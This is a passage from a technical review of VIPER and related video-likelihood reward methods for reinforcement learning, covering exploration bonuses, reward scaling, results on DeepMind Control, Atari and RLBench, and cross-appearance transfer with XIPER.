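The example also shows that no single bonus can serve both of the purposes VIPER has for it. To encourage useful exploration, the bonus should not reward an agent for randomness it already knows about, such as that of a random display. But to match an expert who plays with such a display, the agent needs a reward that offsets the display's randomness for as long as it plays.

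### How much weight the bonus needs

Three sets of experiments varied the weight of the bonus. XIPER, which translates the agent's frames into the style of the expert's videos, uses the same formula as VIPER. Diffusion Reward splits the weight between its video reward and RND, and adds the sparse task reward:

r = (1 − α) r_video + α r_RND + r_task

Here α is the bonus's share, from 0 for no bonus to 1 for no video reward.

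| Method | Bonus | Tasks | Result with no bonus | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER | Plan2Explore | DeepMind Control | Behaviour collapsed | beta = 1 |
| XIPER | Plan2Explore | Three DeepMind Control tasks with a recoloured agent | Better on some tasks, much worse on Cheetah-run | beta = 1 was the most consistent |
| Diffusion Reward | RND | Door and Hammer from Adroit | Large drop in success | α of about 0.95 |

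VIPER and XIPER both used DreamerV3 on DeepMind Control, but their results with the exploration bonus differ. Escontrela and colleagues report that performance improved as beta, the weight on the bonus, increased, whereas Yang and colleagues found that agents did better on some tasks without it. This is probably because tasks differ in how much an agent can gain by doing nothing. In tasks where an idle agent soon fails, such as balancing a pole, the bonus may only draw the agent away from the expert's behaviour. Yang and colleagues averaged each result over only three runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

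In Diffusion Reward, agents did badly when the exploration bonus was very small or very large. Huang and colleagues suggest that an agent with too little bonus gets stuck in a local optimum, while one with too much has too many new things to try and too little guidance from the video reward about which of them an expert would do.

They nevertheless set the share to 0 for one task, Pen, in which a simulated hand has to turn a pen to a target orientation. With a high bonus, the hand learned to drop the pen, which produces many new frames but makes the task impossible to complete. In Door, by contrast, novelty may have helped. When Huang and colleagues removed the sparse task reward, results generally got much worse, but Door held up better than Hammer. They think this is because opening the door achieves the goal and also produces new frames, so RND partly replaced the missing reward. Whether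 novelty helps therefore depends on which new experiences are easiest to reach, and neither the expert videos nor the bonus formula gives the right weight in advance.

### Log-likelihoods that drown the bonus

A share of 0.95 gives the bonus 19 times the weight of the video reward, which sounds like far more than VIPER's beta of 1. But the two numbers are on different scales. Huang and colleagues first standardise the video reward, using its mean and standard deviation on the expert videos:

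r̄ = (r − mean) / (standard deviation)

If the original reward has a standard deviation of 10 nats, a share of 0.95 corresponds to a beta of 190 on the unstandardised reward. Subtracting the constant mean makes no difference when all episodes have the same length.

Without standardisation, differences in log-likelihood can easily be much larger than the bonus. In the worked example with 64 codes, the frame with a well-placed leg scored −7.04 and a frame that the model could only guess at scored −443.6, so a bonus of 1 would not change the agent's choice between them. The scale also varies between tasks, so a bonus weight that works for one may be much too small for another. Huang and colleagues observed large differences between tasks in their own entropy-based reward, which they attributed partly to the objects and movements in each scene.

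Plain VIPER did worse than both AMP and RND. VIPER-std, a variant with standardised rewards, did better than plain VIPER but still worse than Diffusion Reward, so reward scale explains only part of VIPER's poor result.

VIPER-std's improvement on Pen suggests that the log-likelihood may have been so large that the sparse task reward also had little effect. Huang and colleagues say they kept all other settings the same between methods. If those settings include the weight on the exploration bonus, the VIPER agents had no bonus on Pen, and standardisation can only have helped by making the 0-or-1 task reward large enough to matter relative to the log-likelihood.

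Standardisation makes tasks comparable, but it doesn't limit how low the reward can go within a task. Suppose the expert's frames average −7 nats with a standard deviation of 3. A frame that the model could only guess at then gets a standardised reward of −146. Multiplied by the video reward's share of 0.05, this is −7.3, which still outweighs a bonus of 1.

Zhang, Becker-Ehmck and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Knowledge Barriers*, compress the reward instead, with a function called symlog:

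symlog(r) = sign(r) × ln(1 + |r|)

This turns −0.64, −7.04 and −443.6 into −0.49, −2.08 and −6.10, so one terrible frame no longer dominates an episode. However, the total is no longer the log-likelihood of the video, and the ranking of videos can change. For example, two frames at −7.04 have a higher total than one at −0.64 and one at −20 before compression, but a lower total after it (−4.17 against −3.54). The compressed reward penalizes an occasional bad frame less, which may help an agent early in training but moves the objective further from the KL divergence.

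### AIME-v2: starting from imitation

Zhang and colleagues use the compressed reward in AIME-v2, a method that gets the agent out of poor local optima by teaching it to imitate the expert's actions first. The expert videos don't record actions, so the agent has to infer them. Training has three stages:

1. A Plan2Explore agent moves the simulated body around for 2 million steps without any task. Its recordings include actions, and they train a world model that predicts frames from actions.
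2. The policy proposes actions for each expert video. The program feeds them to the world model and adjusts the policy so that the expert's frames become as probable as possible. Actions that would have produced the video score well.
3. The agent practises in the environment. It continues to imitate the expert videos, and it also learns from a VIPER reward on the frames that it produces itself.

In the third stage, the policy maximises

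E_expert[ELBO] + 0.1 × E_agent[V]

ELBO is a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the expert's video under the world model, and V is the agent's estimate of its future VIPER rewards. Imitation guides the policy in states that appear in the expert videos, and the VIPER reward guides it everywhere else. When Zhang and colleagues changed the weight from 0.1 on one task, Walker-run, lower weights slowed learning, and much higher ones sped it up without making it unstable.

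The third stage has no novelty bonus, only a very small reward for varied actions. Most of the method's exploration happens in the first stage, where there is no likelihood reward yet for novelty to compete with. By the time the agent encounters the likelihood reward, it can already move in roughly the right way. In terms of the waiting-expert example, it starts with few clumsy frames, so it is much less likely to settle for standing still.

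For the VIPER reward in these experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained a recurrent video model with the same design as their world model but without actions, in place of the original VQ-GAN and transformer. They trained a separate model for each DeepMind Control task on only ten expert videos of 500 steps each, compared with 50 videos per task in the original VIPER. The model soon overfits with so little data, so they stopped after 500 training steps, compared with 500,000 for Escontrela and colleagues' model.

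To test the effect of longer training, Zhang and colleagues also trained video models for between 100 and 100,000 steps and compared each model's rewards with the true task rewards, on both expert videos and recordings of worse behaviour. The two agreed well up to 1,000 steps. After that, the models fit the expert videos more closely, but the reward got worse because the likelihoods of some very bad episodes rose too. The expert videos begin with the robot lying on the ground, where the simulator places it. An overfitted model also assigns high likelihoods to these frames, so a robot that struggles on the ground near its starting position receives a high reward for the whole episode. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a sharp local maximum that the agent can hardly escape.

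AIME-v2 learned faster than PatchAIL, an adversarial method that scores image patches, on seven of nine DeepMind Control tasks, and typically reached the expert's level within 200,000 steps. To find out which part was responsible, Zhang and colleagues removed the imitation term from the third stage, so the policy still started from imitation but then learned only from the VIPER reward. This version partly solved the walker tasks, with results that depended heavily on the random seed. Agents trained with the original VIPER method, which uses the likelihood reward and an exploration bonus but no imitation, didn't reliably learn good behaviour either.

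This result seems to contradict Escontrela and colleagues, whose agents came close to the expert's level on DeepMind Control with the same combination of rewards. It isn't a direct replication, because the video model, the amount of expert data and the scaling of the reward all differed. Still, the result suggests that VIPER depends on a good video model to succeed, and that a novelty bonus won't reliably get the agent out of the strong local optima a weaker model creates. However, each variant had only three runs, which is few for a method whose results vary so much with the seed.

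Imitation didn't solve every task. In Cartpole-swingup, the agent has to swing a pole up by moving a cart, but the policy learned to drive the cart out of the camera's view. The picture then stayed the same, and the video model gave the empty scene a high likelihood. A novelty bonus might have helped the agent find this trick sooner, but couldn't have made it unattractive for long. AIME-v2 also made little progress on Quadruped-run. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the robot's symmetry caused this, because the model can't tell which action belongs to which leg when the robot starts on the ground.

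They then replaced the VIPER reward with the true task reward on these two tasks and on Cheetah-run, where AIME-v2 had also done less well. With only the reward changed, the agents performed well on all three. Evidently, the policy, the world model and the imitation term were good enough to learn the tasks, and the likelihood reward had caused the poor results.

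## Results on DeepMind Control, Atari and RLBench

VIPER's main evaluation covers 28 tasks: 15 from DeepMind Control, seven Atari games and six from RLBench. The agents received only images and learned from the likelihood reward plus an exploration bonus. Escontrela and colleagues scored the agents on each benchmark's true task reward and compared them with a task oracle, an agent trained on that reward. VIPER came close to the oracle on DeepMind Control and Atari and beat it on RLBench.

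### The expert videos and the comparison agents

For DeepMind Control and Atari, the researchers trained expert agents on the true task reward. They recorded 1,000 episodes of each expert and kept the best 50 for each DeepMind Control task and the best 100 for each Atari game. For RLBench, a motion planner with access to the exact state of the scene produced 100 demonstrations per task.

| | DeepMind Control | Atari | RLBench |
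|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 15 | 7 | 6 |
| Expert videos per task | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Source of the videos | Agents trained on the task reward | Agents trained on the task reward | Motion planner |
| Video models | One for all tasks | One for all games | Single-task models |
| Learning algorithms | DrQ and DreamerV3 | DreamerV3 | DreamerV3 |
| VIPER compared with the oracle | Slightly worse | Somewhat worse | Better |

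Each result is an average over three runs. Escontrela and colleagues published learning curves for individual tasks, without a table of final scores, so only the comparisons between whole suites are reliable.

The other baseline was AMP, the adversarial method from character animation, in two versions. The single-task version trained the discriminator on expert videos of the current task only. The multi-task version used expert videos of every task in the suite, which is closer to what VIPER's video model was trained on.

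Keeping only the best episodes probably helped VIPER. An agent's 50 best runs out of 1,000 are probably more alike than 50 random ones, and maximising likelihood comes closer to copying the expert when the expert's videos vary less. In games that involve chance, however, the best episodes also have more good luck than average, so the video model may assign ordinary bad luck a low likelihood, as it would poor play.

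### DeepMind Control

The oracle had two advantages over VIPER on this suite. It learned from the true reward, which is dense on many of these tasks, and it received the simulator's internal state instead of images. The small performance gap between them therefore reflects the effects of both replacing the true reward and learning from pixels. A third agent, trained from pixels with the true reward, would have separated these effects.

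*Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports DreamerV3's scores under those conditions after a million simulator steps. DreamerV3 averaged 998 out of 1,000 on Cartpole-balance, 971 on catching a ball in a cup, 618 on Cheetah-run and 121 on swinging up a two-jointed pendulum. The average for a suite therefore depends heavily on which tasks it includes. On some tasks, agents can also score points after learning very little. PPO, an older algorithm, did badly on most of these tasks but still averaged 353 on Cartpole-balance.

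Three runs per task is also a small sample. Over ten runs, DreamerV3 averaged 725 on Cartpole-swingup, with a 95% confidence interval from 603 to 807. With three runs, the interval would be nearly twice as wide. An average over 15 tasks varies much less, so the finding that VIPER came close to the oracle on the whole suite is more reliable than any conclusion about a single task.

### Why AMP did worse

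Both versions of AMP did worse than VIPER on DeepMind Control, and the multi-task version did far worse than the single-task one. Escontrela and colleagues suggest that mode collapse may be responsible, in which the discriminator learns to classify every frame of the current task as the agent's, so the agent gets the same low reward whatever it does.

AMP's reward formula shows how this could happen. Suppose that the discriminator has no task label. Half of its training frames come from experts on all 15 tasks, and the other half come from an agent that is practising only the cheetah task. Even if the agent runs exactly like the expert, cheetah frames are 15 times as common in the agent's half as in the experts'. The best possible discriminator then gives each of them a score of

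(1/15 − 1) / (1/15 + 1) = −0.875

AMP converts this score into a reward of 0.12. If the discriminator had trained on cheetah videos alone, the same perfect run would have scored 0 and received a reward of 0.75. A frame that no expert would produce receives a reward of 0 in either case, so the difference in reward between a hopeless agent and a perfect one is about five-sixths smaller than it would be with cheetah videos alone.

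VIPER's video model avoids this because it predicts each frame from the task label and the previous frames. Once those frames show a running cheetah, the videos of the other 14 tasks don't lower the probability of the next stride.

Training on many tasks can't explain why the single-task version also did worse than VIPER. Even on one task, a discriminator can become too good at telling the agent's behaviour from the expert's. *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (2025) reports that this happened to IQ-MPC, another imitation method, when it learned Cheetah Run from images. If the discriminator can always tell the two apart, small improvements in the agent's behaviour barely change its reward.

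A more basic problem with the comparison is that Escontrela and colleagues stopped the AMP runs on DeepMind Control early. The curves show that AMP learned more slowly than VIPER, but not how well it would eventually have performed.

Later results for adversarial imitation on this suite are mixed. Yang and colleagues trained two adversarial baselines with DreamerV3, and both learned unstably and performed poorly. One ran for the full 10 million steps, but they stopped the other at 5 million because it had already settled into a local optimum. However, the agents here looked different from the experts, which made the task harder for every method.

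Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, had more success with LAIfO, a recent adversarial method, when the agent and expert looked the same. They compared it with their own method, Mirror, on 13 DeepMind Control tasks, where the advantage they report for Mirror is faster learning. On Atari, LAIfO achieved only limited returns. Adversarial imitation from pixels can evidently work on DeepMind Control with suitable settings, so part of VIPER's lead there may come from using AMP as the baseline.

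### Atari

The seven Atari games are Assault, Atlantis, Boxing, Freeway, Kangaroo, Pong and Zaxxon. VIPER performed nearly as well as the oracle, which learned from the game's score, and better than AMP. Hiding the scoreboard from the video model improved VIPER's results.

Escontrela and colleagues summarise the seven games with a human-normalised mean. For each game, they calculate

(agent's score − random player's score) / (human's score − random player's score)

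and then average the results. A value of 1 means that the agent is as good as the human player, but there is no upper limit, so one game can dominate the average. If an agent scores 1 on six games and 30 on the seventh, its mean is 5.1. An agent can therefore approach the oracle's mean without approaching the oracle on most of the games.

The low returns that Ryu and colleagues report for VIPER on the same seven games come from an early part of the original experiment. Ryu and colleagues didn't run VIPER again. They read the returns from the curve that Escontrela and colleagues had published, used only the first million decisions, and rescaled the returns to a percentage of their own experts' scores. The low returns show that VIPER learns slowly on Atari, not that it fails, so they don't contradict the original result.

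Mirror did much better than VIPER over the same number of decisions. Mirror uses a video model to generate the frames that should come next, and a second network predicts which actions would produce them. The agent carries out those actions, and the second network learns from what happened. Ryu and colleagues conclude that a video model's predictions are a better source of supervision than its likelihoods.

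That may well be true, but their comparison also changes the expert data. Mirror's video models for these benchmarks trained on between 3.5 and 13 million transitions per task. The data included many recoveries, in which the expert took over from a state the agent had reached and showed how to continue. Ryu and colleagues found these recoveries essential because their experts' ordinary recordings had too little variety. VIPER's Atari model trained on 100 of the best episodes per game, which are unlikely to show many recoveries from a beginner's mistakes.

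### RLBench

RLBench is the only suite on which VIPER beat the task oracle. Escontrela and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark's sparse rewards, which come only after a long sequence of correct actions. Suppose a task has four stages and an untrained agent has a one in ten chance of getting through each. It completes the whole task about once in 10,000 episodes, and until then the oracle learns nothing. If the reward also rises at the end of each stage, as a likelihood reward may, the agent gets useful feedback after about ten attempts and can learn the stages one by one.

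The result therefore shows the value of demonstrations as much as that of likelihoods, because the VIPER agent benefited from 100 videos of a planner completing the task and the oracle had none. Isolating the benefit of VIPER's reward would require comparing it with another way of using the same videos, such as adding a different video-based reward to the sparse one.

VIPER did poorly in tests on other robot benchmarks. Li and colleagues found that adding VIPER's reward to a sparse reward and an exploration bonus lowered the average success rate on both Meta-World and ManiSkill. On Meta-World, the agent ended training with a success rate of at least 80% on six of the 12 tasks without VIPER's reward, but on only four with it.

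These results are compatible with the RLBench result. On half of the Meta-World tasks, the agent could find the sparse reward by exploring, so a second reward added little and could lead the agent away from the goal. On RLBench, the oracle apparently found the reward too rarely to learn from it. VIPER probably has the biggest advantage on tasks where the reward is that hard to find, provided that its own agent can make some progress.

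The RLBench result is also the hardest of the three to check, because Escontrela and colleagues released expert videos and trained video models for DeepMind Control and Atari but not for RLBench.

### Comparing predicted and true returns

Before training any agents, Escontrela and colleagues scored 40 expert and random trajectories to check whether the likelihood reward agreed with the task reward. The total likelihood reward rose with the true return. Yang and colleagues repeated this check for XIPER with 100 expert and random trajectories of the cheetah, and the two rewards agreed closely, both step by step and over whole episodes.

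A reward that failed this test would be useless, but passing it is easy. With two widely separated groups, almost any reward that tells them apart will have a high correlation with the true return. Suppose that half of the trajectories come from experts and half from random behaviour, and that within each group the standard deviation of both returns is a tenth of the gap between the groups. Even if the likelihood reward ranks the trajectories in each group in exactly the wrong order, the overall correlation is

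(0.25 − 0.01) / (0.25 + 0.01) = 0.92

If the ranking within each group is random, the correlation is 0.96. Neither reward could guide an agent through the intermediate stages of learning, when the agent is better than random but far from expert.

In a harder test, Li and colleagues changed the order of frames in expert videos from Meta-World, so that every frame still came from an expert but the sequence no longer made sense. Shuffling nearby frames lowered VIPER's reward by 10.2%, and rearranging longer chunks lowered it by 9.3%. The reward therefore depends on how the behaviour unfolds, not only on how each frame looks. But a real agent can't produce frames in an impossible order, so this test doesn't cover the mistakes that agents actually make.

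### What changes once an agent optimises the reward

During training, the agent searches for behaviour with a high reward, including behaviour that the video model rewards highly by mistake. No fixed set of recordings can reveal this problem.

Suppose that one in 10,000 episodes of random behaviour contains such a mistake. A sample of 40 random episodes has a 0.4% chance of including one. An agent that trains for 10 million steps goes through 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, so even if it kept acting at random, it would have a 63% chance of coming across the mistake. If it does, reinforcement learning makes the behaviour more frequent because the reward is high. A mistake too rare to affect the correlation can therefore determine the whole policy. This is essentially what happened in the Cartpole-swingup experiment by Zhang and colleagues, whose agent learned to drive the cart out of the picture.

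The main experiments provide the best evidence that VIPER's reward remains reliable during training. The DeepMind Control agents optimised this reward throughout training and still finished with high true returns. Their average return could not have come so close to the oracle's if they had exploited serious errors in the reward on many tasks.

That evidence applies only to the video models and tasks tested. Li and colleagues' results offer weak evidence that the reward can misdirect agents later in training. With VIPER's reward, agents reached 80% success at some point on five Meta-World tasks but finished above that level on only four. On ManiSkill, they reached it on two tasks and finished above it on one. Without VIPER's reward, the count stayed at six on Meta-World and fell from three to two on ManiSkill. Each drop was only one task, so it could easily be due to chance.

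A more informative check would compare the two rewards on the agent's own episodes throughout training. If the likelihood reward keeps rising while the true return levels off or falls, the agent is exploiting the video model.

### Looking like the expert without finishing the task

Even a perfectly accurate video model can reward an agent that fails its task. For example, a robot arm can copy almost all of a demonstration without picking up the object. This is less of a problem on many DeepMind Control tasks, where the true reward depends on posture or speed at every moment, so an agent that looks like the expert nearly all the time earns nearly all of the reward.

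A robot arm lifting the lid off a saucepan might follow the expert's path but close its gripper a centimetre too high and rise without the lid. Until it rises, the frames look almost exactly like the expert's. The codes that represent the lid then differ from those in a successful lift, and the reward drops. But VIPER's RLBench models take only four frames at a time, so the failed grasp soon drops out of their context. The remaining frames show an arm above a covered saucepan, which is also how a demonstration might begin.

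The penalty for missing the lid may therefore last only a few frames, and it could be smaller than the penalty for moving in an unusual way. The agent could even recover some reward by repeatedly approaching the lid. A longer context would help, as would a separate test of whether the lid is off. The sparse task reward that Li et al. and Huang et al. gave their agents is such a test, but adding a task reward would remove VIPER's main advantage, which is not needing one.

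### The task reward behind the scenes

The VIPER agents never received the task reward, but on DeepMind Control and Atari, Escontrela and colleagues used that reward to train the experts and then to select their best episodes. If a task already has a reward good enough to train an expert, there is little practical need for VIPER.

This is a reasonable shortcut for a benchmark, because it provides plenty of consistent videos and the true reward is needed to measure the result. The method would work the same way with videos of people, but it is unclear whether it would perform as well, because people vary more than a trained network does and their videos would include hesitations and mistakes. The RLBench demonstrations are a partial exception, since a planner produced them without using a reward. But the planner had access to the exact state of the scene, and its movements are probably more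 regular than a person's.

The researchers also used the task reward to compare settings, measuring how the exploration bonus, the context length and the type of video model affected the agents' performance. VIPER is intended for situations where no such reward is available, so a user would have to judge the agents' behaviour by eye or hope that settings chosen on a benchmark carry over. The video model's training likelihood might not help much either, as Jaegle and colleagues found with FORM.

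### Later tests

Yang and colleagues have come closest to repeating the DeepMind Control experiments. They trained VIPER with DreamerV3 on eight tasks in which the expert was orange and the agent was grey. VIPER performed reasonably well even though the method does not correct for the colour difference. This supports the original result, because a second group obtained useful behaviour from the same kind of reward under harder conditions.

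Ryu and colleagues tested VIPER in a much more demanding environment, the game Minecraft. The agent acts 20 times a second, each time choosing among more than 4,000 combinations of keys and buttons while also moving the mouse. The expert videos showed human players. The four tasks, taken from the BASALT competition, were finding a cave, making a waterfall, building an animal pen and building a village house. VIPER's success rate was 0% on all four. Mirror found a cave in 82% of its attempts and made a waterfall in 36%, but it never succeeded at either building task.

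Another Minecraft test suggests why VIPER failed. Ryu and colleagues gave agents ten short tasks, such as chopping down a tree or climbing a hill, with ten attempts at each. VIPER succeeded in 2% of attempts. An agent that paired Mirror's video model with an action network trained only on random play succeeded in 42%. Random play is evidently enough to learn what many of the keys do, whereas an agent with only a likelihood reward has to find good combinations of keys by trial and error. Ryu and colleagues also report that VIPER struggled to learn Minecraft's actions.

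All of VIPER's original tests took place in simulators. Li and colleagues tried its reward on a physical robot arm, using 150 demonstrations of three tasks, such as putting an object into a basket. They scored the recordings with each of four reward models and trained a policy on each set of scores, without further practice. They gave each policy ten attempts at every task.

| Reward | Successes in 30 attempts |
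|---|---|
| VIPER | 5 |
| Diffusion Reward | 8 |
| ReWiND, which estimates progress through the task | 13 |
| DiTaR | 25 |

This differs from how VIPER normally works, because the agent couldn't explore and the reward could only influence which recorded actions it copied. The likelihood reward would favour the most predictable moments in the demonstrations. In a task like placing a bottle on a plate, those are more likely to be the steady movements between objects than the moments when the gripper closes or lets go.

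## When the agent's frames look unlike the expert's

The likelihood reward adds up the log-probabilities of all the codes in a frame, so it depends on everything in the picture, including details irrelevant to the task. If the expert's robot was orange and the agent's is grey, the score can change even when the agent moves perfectly. Researchers have tried hiding such differences from the video model, training it on videos that include them, translating the agent's frames into the expert's style, and subtracting the likelihood under a second model.

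### How irrelevant differences change the reward

The codes in a frame can be divided into those that show the behaviour and those that show everything else:

ln p(frame | past) = Σ_behaviour ln p(code | earlier codes) + Σ_rest ln p(code | earlier codes)

*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) uses the same split to explain why likelihoods are bad at recognising unfamiliar data. Ren and colleagues trained a model on the DNA of known bacteria and hoped it would give lower likelihoods to DNA from other bacteria. But a familiar sequence had a higher likelihood than an unfamiliar one only about 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The likelihood depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in the sequence, which varies from 16.5% to 75% between bacteria and isn't specific to the ones the model had learned.

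In VIPER, the harm from the second sum depends on how it varies. Suppose the agent's unfamiliar colour lowers the reward by 20 nats in every frame. This constant shift doesn't change the best policy if all episodes have the same length. If the background flickers at random, the penalty varies from frame to frame, so the agent needs more experience to learn which actions help.

The worst case is a penalty that the agent can avoid without doing the task. A robot of the wrong colour lowers the reward by 20 nats per frame only while it is in the picture, so moving it out of view could raise the discounted return by up to 2,000 nats with γ = 0.99. The Cartpole-swingup agent increased its reward in a similar way by driving its cart out of view, even though the cart looked exactly like the expert's.

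An unfamiliar appearance doesn't always lower the score. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* reports that changing the hue throughout a clip, or darkening the clip, lowered V-JEPA 2's average prediction error. In three other models, which predict the results of a robot's actions, colour changes raised the error even though the simulated physics stayed the same. These are errors in predicting learned features, so they are only indirect evidence about likelihoods.

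The same tests suggest that some representations are less sensitive to colour than others. In the first layer of a large V-JEPA 2 model, changing a video's hue moved its features by about 57% of the typical distance between unrelated videos, compared with about 8% in the last layer. VIPER's codes come from an encoder trained to reproduce a picture's appearance, so they have to record its colours.

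### The scoreboard in Pong

VIPER's video model for Pong learned from a skilled agent's best episodes, in which the opponent never scored. An agent that has just started learning misses the ball and loses points almost immediately, so its frames soon show a score that never appeared in the training data. Escontrela and colleagues found that their agent began to behave erratically once the opponent had scored. They masked the scoreboard in the video model's input frames, and the results improved.

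The expert videos fit two rules equally well, and the model could have learned either "the opponent's score stays as it was in the previous frame" or "the opponent's score is always 0". A new digit is unlikely for only one frame under the first rule, but in every frame until the game ends under the second. If the digit takes up four codes and the model gives each a probability of 0.01, the penalty is 18.4 nats per frame.

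Even so, a steady penalty wouldn't explain erratic play, because the agent can't remove it by moving its paddle differently. More likely, the unfamiliar digit also disturbed the model's predictions for the ball and the paddles. The transformer predicts each code from all the earlier ones, and the scoreboard's codes come before the playing field's in raster order because the scoreboard is at the top of the screen.

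*Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions* (2025) describes this kind of interference in DINO-WM, a model that predicts what a robot's camera will show after each action. When an unfamiliar object was in view, the model distorted it and also predicted false movements of the familiar robot and the familiar object it was handling. The proposed remedy, ReOI, is a little like an automatic mask. It changes the observation to reduce the interference, has the model predict again, and puts the unfamiliar object back into the prediction. ReOI is for planning, but a likelihood reward could have the same problem whenever something new appears in the frame.

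Masking the scoreboard is easy, but it requires knowing which part of the picture is irrelevant, and that part has to stay in one place. The score hardly affects how to play the next point in Pong, but in a game with a fuel gauge, masking the gauge could hide the reason for the expert's next move.

Masking the scoreboard also makes the Atari experiment a fairer test. The on-screen score shows the task reward, so a video model that sees it may reward the agent for frames with high scores. With the scoreboard hidden, the reward has to come from the gameplay.

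### From one robot arm to another

Another way to deal with a difference in appearance is to include both appearances in the training videos. Escontrela and colleagues tested this in RLBench with two robot arms, a Sawyer and a Franka. They collected demonstrations of 23 tasks with the Sawyer and 30 with the Franka, with 20 tasks in common. They then trained a policy for the Franka on a task that the videos showed only with the Sawyer, and the video model's likelihoods provided a usable reward.

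This is possible because the model's training data included both the arm and the task. The data showed the Franka in 30 other tasks, and the 20 shared tasks showed how the same job looks with each arm. The test therefore shows that the model can handle a new combination of a familiar arm and a familiar task, which is a weaker result than recognising the task with an arm absent from the training data.

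The evidence is narrow. The two sets of demonstrations cover 33 different tasks, or 66 combinations of task and arm. The model trained on videos of 53 combinations, leaving out the other 13. Only three of those 13 involve the Franka, and the experiment trained a policy on one of them. Both arms also worked in the same simulator, so the test doesn't show whether the reward would transfer to a real robot, or from a human hand to a robot gripper. Huang and colleagues examine a related question by applying Diffusion Reward to tasks missing from its training videos.

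### XIPER: translating the agent's frames

XIPER is for cases in which no expert video shows a body like the agent's. Yang and colleagues presented it in June 2026, and its project page, *RL from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Models* (2026), lists it as an ECML paper. It puts a translation model in front of a VIPER-style video model. The translation model takes a frame from the agent's environment and redraws it in the style of the expert's videos. If T stands for this translation, the reward is

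rₜ = ln p(T(xₜ₊₁) | T(xₜ₋ₖ₊₁), …, T(xₜ)) + β bₜ

If the agent is grey and the expert is orange, for example, the program turns the recent frames and the new frame orange, and the video model then scores the new frame given the recent ones. If T leaves every frame unchanged, the formula is the same as VIPER's.

The video model trains only on expert videos, while the translation model trains on images from both environments, which Yang and colleagues collect by having the robot act at random. The images are unpaired, so nobody has to match each image of an orange robot with one of a grey robot in the same pose. The translation model learns to produce images that, as a group, look like those from the expert's environment, while keeping the content of each original.

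Random behaviour is useful here because it keeps the two groups of images comparable. Suppose the orange images came from an expert and mostly showed a cheetah running, while the grey ones came from a beginner and mostly showed it on its back. The easiest way to make the groups match would be to turn fallen grey cheetahs into running orange ones, and the video model would then give high rewards for falling over.

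But this requirement limits where XIPER can be used. Expert videos from the internet don't come with footage of the same body moving at random in the same place. Such footage is easy to collect in a simulator, which is where Yang and colleagues' expert videos come from.

### Recoloured and reshaped robots

Yang and colleagues tested XIPER on eight DeepMind Control tasks in which the agent had a different colour from the expert, and on three in which it had a different shape, such as a thicker pole in a balancing task. They compared XIPER with VIPER and two adversarial methods, XAIL and TPIL-Dv3. All the agents learned without the task reward.

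| Method | Eight recoloured tasks | Three reshaped tasks |
|---|---|---|
| XIPER | Best on most tasks | Best on most tasks |
| VIPER | Reasonably good | Collapsed |
| XAIL and TPIL-Dv3 | Poor and unstable | Poor and unstable |

The paper gives a total of 12 tasks in a figure caption but lists only 11 (8 + 3) in the text. According to the caption, XIPER beat all the baselines on nine tasks, so it did not come first on either two or three, depending on which total is correct. The discrepancy doesn't affect the main result.

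VIPER's fair performance on the recoloured tasks is consistent with a steady penalty, since the robot is the wrong colour whether it runs well or badly. The encoder may also help, because it learned its codebook from orange robots and may encode a patch of grey leg as an orange one. Yang and colleagues say only that video models can sometimes generalise over simple changes such as colour.

A change of shape matters more because it affects where things are and how they move. At every angle, a thicker pole covers different patches of the code grid than the original pole did. A body with different proportions may need a different gait, in which case a model of the original expert would assign a low likelihood to even the best possible movement. The penalty then varies with the agent's behaviour and can favour the wrong actions.

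Translation can correct differences in appearance more easily than differences in dynamics. It can redraw a thick pole as a thin one at the same angle, and the two poles balance in much the same way. But XIPER doesn't change the physics. If a heavier robot can't accelerate as fast as the expert, its translated frames will still show it moving slowly.

Yang and colleagues also checked the combined model by generating video. It predicted an orange expert performing the task when given the first frame of a grey agent, and a balanced pole when given a thick pole. The translated frames were therefore close enough to the expert's for the video model to continue them sensibly.

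These tasks are difficult for the adversarial baselines because a classifier can distinguish the agent from the expert by colour alone, without learning anything about movement. XAIL and TPIL-Dv3 are designed for such settings but still perform poorly, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the instability of adversarial imitation.

### How good the translation has to be

Yang and colleagues trained translation models of varying quality for three of the recoloured tasks and then trained agents on the resulting rewards. They measured quality by the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares two groups of images. A standard image-recognition network turns each image into a list of features. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of the two groups, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ are their covariance matrices, then

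FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID means that the two groups are more alike.

The agents did badly on all three tasks when the FID was high. Results depended on the task when it was middling. On forgiving tasks that involve running or walking, agents sometimes did as well as or better than they did with the best translation. On Cartpole-balance, a slightly worse FID made the agent fail completely.

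Balancing a pole depends on small differences in angle. If the pole is 20 pixels long in the image, a translation that moves its tip sideways by one pixel changes its apparent angle by about 3 degrees. The video model may then give its highest reward to a pole that is actually leaning, and an agent that holds the pole at that angle will soon drop it. A running cheetah can keep running despite errors of this size because one misplaced foot hardly changes the stride.

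FID can also miss errors in individual poses because it compares groups of images. A translation could shift half the poles slightly to the left and half slightly to the right and still score well. Someone choosing a translation model for a precise task would need to check that it preserves individual poses, for instance by translating simulated frames in which the true angle is known.

Yang and colleagues say that training on data from random actions is a limitation for tasks that require long, precise behaviour. Random actions may never produce some of the poses that an expert uses. A randomly controlled walker spends most of its time on the ground, so the translation model's training data would include few upright poses. As the agent improves, it reaches more of these poses, and the reward depends more on translations the model had little training for. Yang and colleagues suggest collecting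 the data with better exploration, or training the translation model alongside the policy.

### Scoring a real robot arm

XIPER would be especially useful if expert videos from a simulator could provide rewards for a real robot. Yang and colleagues studied this with a Lynx robot arm that must reach a target from a random starting position. They trained the translation model on random movements of the simulated and real arms, and the video model only on simulated expert videos.

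The translated images looked like simulator images, without the cables and other hardware visible in the real ones. The translation also worked on recordings of a real arm doing the task well, though its training data contained only random movement. An arm is an easier case than a walker, since a randomly moving arm can pass through many of the positions it needs for reaching.

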